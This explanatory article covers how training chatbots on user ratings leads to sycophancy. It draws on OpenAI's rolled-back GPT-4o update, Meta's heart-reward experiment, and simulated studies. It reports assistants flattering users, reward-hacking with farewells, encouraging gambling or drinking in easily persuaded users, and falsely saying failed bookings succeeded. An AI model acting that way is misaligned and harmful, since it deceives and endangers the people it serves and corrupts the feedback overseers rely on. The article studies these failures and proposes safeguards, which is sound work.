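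Published averages can hide poor results in some places. DiDi's system raised drivers' income by 1.3% on average across five cities, but in one of them income fell by 0.7%. Commercial secrecy makes such results harder to examine. DiDi did not name the main measure it used to judge the full rollout, and Alibaba withheld details of its stock system.

The headline figures also don't reflect the work needed to achieve them. Luo and colleagues found that no off-the-shelf algorithm worked without major changes, and many of their fixes depended on long discussions with cooling engineers. A building owner who bought only the algorithm would have little reason to expect savings of 9 or 13%. Nearly all the confirmed deployments in the survey come from a few very large technology companies, which have the staff to do this work and enough transactions that even a 0.2% gain can pay for it. The exception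 is a budget hotel chain, which limited its agent to recommending an average discount that managers could understand.

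## Assistants trained on users' ratings

Developers can't directly measure the quality of a chatbot's advice, as they can a cooling plant's energy use or a video site's watch time, so they often rely on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. These ratings cost almost nothing to collect and come from the people who use the assistant. But they can also reward it for flattering users and agreeing with them when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

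### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI already trained the model with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wanted to make better use of user feedback and had often found these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users.

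OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a new reward can reduce the old one's influence even if nobody alters the old one. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.50. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.60. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

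Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the behaviour of a small group of users given the new version with that of other users, and the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

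The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model's replies were validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. That night, staff changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The work was still under way in October 2026, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*.

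### What the accounts leave unproven

OpenAI has not published a test in which it removed the ratings reward and kept the other changes. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes only that each change "may have played a part". Restoring the old version doesn't show which change was responsible, because it reversed all of them at once. The shorter account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an ordinary part of training, so it is unclear how much influence ratings had before the update.

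Some of the behaviour began before the update. OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

Sycophancy can also arise without any ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three openly documented models, using three benchmarks. Training on preferences between answers raised sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models learned from example answers. The study did not test thumbs-up data from a live product, so ratings may still have made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

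Short-term feedback may be only part of the cause of the sycophancy. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but managers overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success. If so, a longer-term measure than a single rating also favoured the sycophantic model.

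### An assistant trained to earn hearts

Meta ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which messages from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart from users, and used its predictions as a reward for the chatbot. They released three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of this reward, with at least a million prompts for each. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three.

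| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

At the highest weight, the chatbot received about 280 more hearts per million messages, but it also said "bye" in about 21,000 more of those messages. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye more often, a mild form of reward hacking. In one example, it answered a greeting with a farewell.

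The versions were otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence that the hearts changed the chatbot's behaviour. The fall in helpfulness is less certain, because that score came from another model trained on paid annotators' judgements rather than from the users.

### Who rates, and when

Users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Users rarely gave one to a refusal, even when refusing was right. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

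A small difference in who leaves ratings can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a company compares an agreeable version of its assistant with a candid one, using ratings from 2% of its 10,000 users. One in ten users wants reassurance, and 11% of them leave a rating, compared with 1% of everyone else.

| Users | Number | Number who rate | Like the agreeable version | Like the candid version |
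|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want reassurance | 1,000 | 110 | 90% | 40% |
| Others | 9,000 | 90 | 60% | 80% |
| All users | 10,000 | | 63% | 76% |
| Those who rate | | 200 | 76.5% | 58% |

Users like the candid version more, by 13 points, but it scores 18.5 points lower in the ratings. The company could correct for this by dividing each rating by the probability that this kind of user leaves one, as recommenders do with their stored probabilities. It would need to know which users wanted reassurance, though, and a thumbs-up doesn't record that.

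*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that training on such ratings makes a model more agreeable if, roughly, among the answers it already gives, those that agree with the user earn a higher average reward than the rest. The ratings in this example meet that condition, although most users prefer candour.

The timing of ratings also creates a bias, even if every user rates. A user whom the assistant encourages to leave a job can click thumbs-up within seconds, but may need months to find out whether the advice was good. The thumbs-up stays in the log even if the advice was bad. OpenAI has not published who rated GPT-4o or when, so nobody outside the company can tell how much either bias contributed to the April update.

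### Learning which users are easiest to please

An assistant that can recognise the users who reward flattery may flatter only them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had a language model play each user and score the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. They then repeatedly retrained the assistant on the top sixteenth of conversations, treated as thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth, treated as thumbs-down.

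In one setting, users asked for advice on problems such as gambling or drinking. Most rated sound advice highly, but 2% gave high ratings to answers that encouraged the harmful habit. The assistant learned to encourage the habit in that 2% and continued to advise the others properly. It told the two groups apart by background notes that described some users as easily convinced. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue.

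In another version, the two groups started with identical descriptions, so the assistant could tell the groups apart only from the conversation. Even so, after training, 75% of conversations with easily won users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows that an assistant can learn through training to identify such users, but not how many exist or how real users would rate the advice.

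In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an assistant can't see what each user wants. They trained a language model with simulated users who reacted to its replies, and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

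Before training, the model cleared 34% of the posters whom readers had found at fault. This figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of users who wanted validation. Asking for honesty made little difference. In the runs with validation-seeking users, the rise averaged 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points for those who didn't. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before training, but it cleared both groups more readily.

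When the simulated users stated their goals during training, the result was closer to Williams and colleagues' finding. The model cleared at least 96% of posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. The information an assistant has about its users therefore affects who receives the bad advice. Adding customer profiles or memory might concentrate the harm on fewer people, though that is an inference from simulations. OpenAI reports that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

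Standard benchmarks missed much of the change in both studies. If an assistant starts giving harmful advice to 2% of users and treats the rest well, its average rate of harmful advice rises by only 2 points. A test with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including none of them.

### Satisfaction scores and closed tickets

Another problem in customer service is that customers often can't see whether the agent did what they asked. Kongsilp (2026) tested this in *Learning through Discernment* with a small language model that served simulated airline and retail customers. Each night, the agent trained on the conversations in which a separate model judged the customer satisfied. This method is simpler than full reinforcement learning but uses the same feedback.

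The judge assessed the customers' satisfaction correctly, and their thanks were sincere. But customers never saw the database that held the results, and only 47 of the 232 conversations selected for training had succeeded. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks the agent completed fell from 23% to 4%, averaged over three runs.

A comparison agent that learned only from true successes also fell, to 13%, so some of the damage came from the nightly training itself. With three runs each, the gap between the two agents could be due to chance. The gap was much clearer on airline tasks, where the comparison agent finished at 35% and the other at 2%.

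Williams and colleagues found that an agent can learn to create such mistakes. Their simulated booking tool always failed, and users gave low scores when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to report that the booking had gone through.

Applying these results to real satisfaction surveys is an inference, but the mechanism is the same. A customer who is told a refund is coming may give five stars that day, then find two weeks later that it hasn't arrived.

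None of these experiments tested closed-ticket counts, so the argument about them is more speculative. Suppose agent A solves 70 of 100 customers' problems and 10 customers give up, while agent B solves 55 and 35 customers give up. If the system closes a ticket when the customer stops replying, A has 80 closed tickets and B has 90. An agent rewarded for closed tickets would learn to behave like B.

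### Using ratings more safely

User ratings can still reveal faults that testers miss. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o within two days of completing the release, while monitoring early use and user feedback. Ratings can also help assess a product as a whole. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the predicted and actual rates of hearts correlated at 0.95. New users who gave hearts more often were also somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. But the researchers had not trained these versions to earn hearts, so the correlation may weaken once a chatbot is trained to earn them.

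This is a reason to use ratings to decide what to investigate before using them as a reward. When a user gives a thumbs-down, someone can check what happened in the conversation, so that the agent is not penalised for a correct refusal. To compare two versions, the company can ask randomly chosen users about each. In the example above, 200 answers about each version would usually be enough to show that people prefer the candid one, if nearly everyone replies.

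If a company does train on ratings, Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions. In a simulated shop where customers knew what they had received, an early judge counted polite thanks as success, and three of five agents collapsed. With a stricter judge, four of five agents performed close to the level of agents trained on true outcomes for the first two weeks. They then declined too, possibly because the judge accepted only about two examples a day. Kongsilp therefore also suggests adding verified outcomes to the training data. For a refund, that would mean checking that the money arrived.

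Filters and safety examples are less dependable. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking customers out of making them. Adding safety examples improved benchmark scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. Lowering the weight on ratings helps, but even the smaller weight in Meta's test nearly tripled the use of "bye". Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but have not tested this.

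Checking that raters agree with one another is not enough either, because raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues instead recommend auditing the mix of users, adding some who reward disagreement, and testing the assistant on people who are known to be wrong and who ask for honesty. An invoice department could run the same test with clerks who insist on paying a duplicate invoice.
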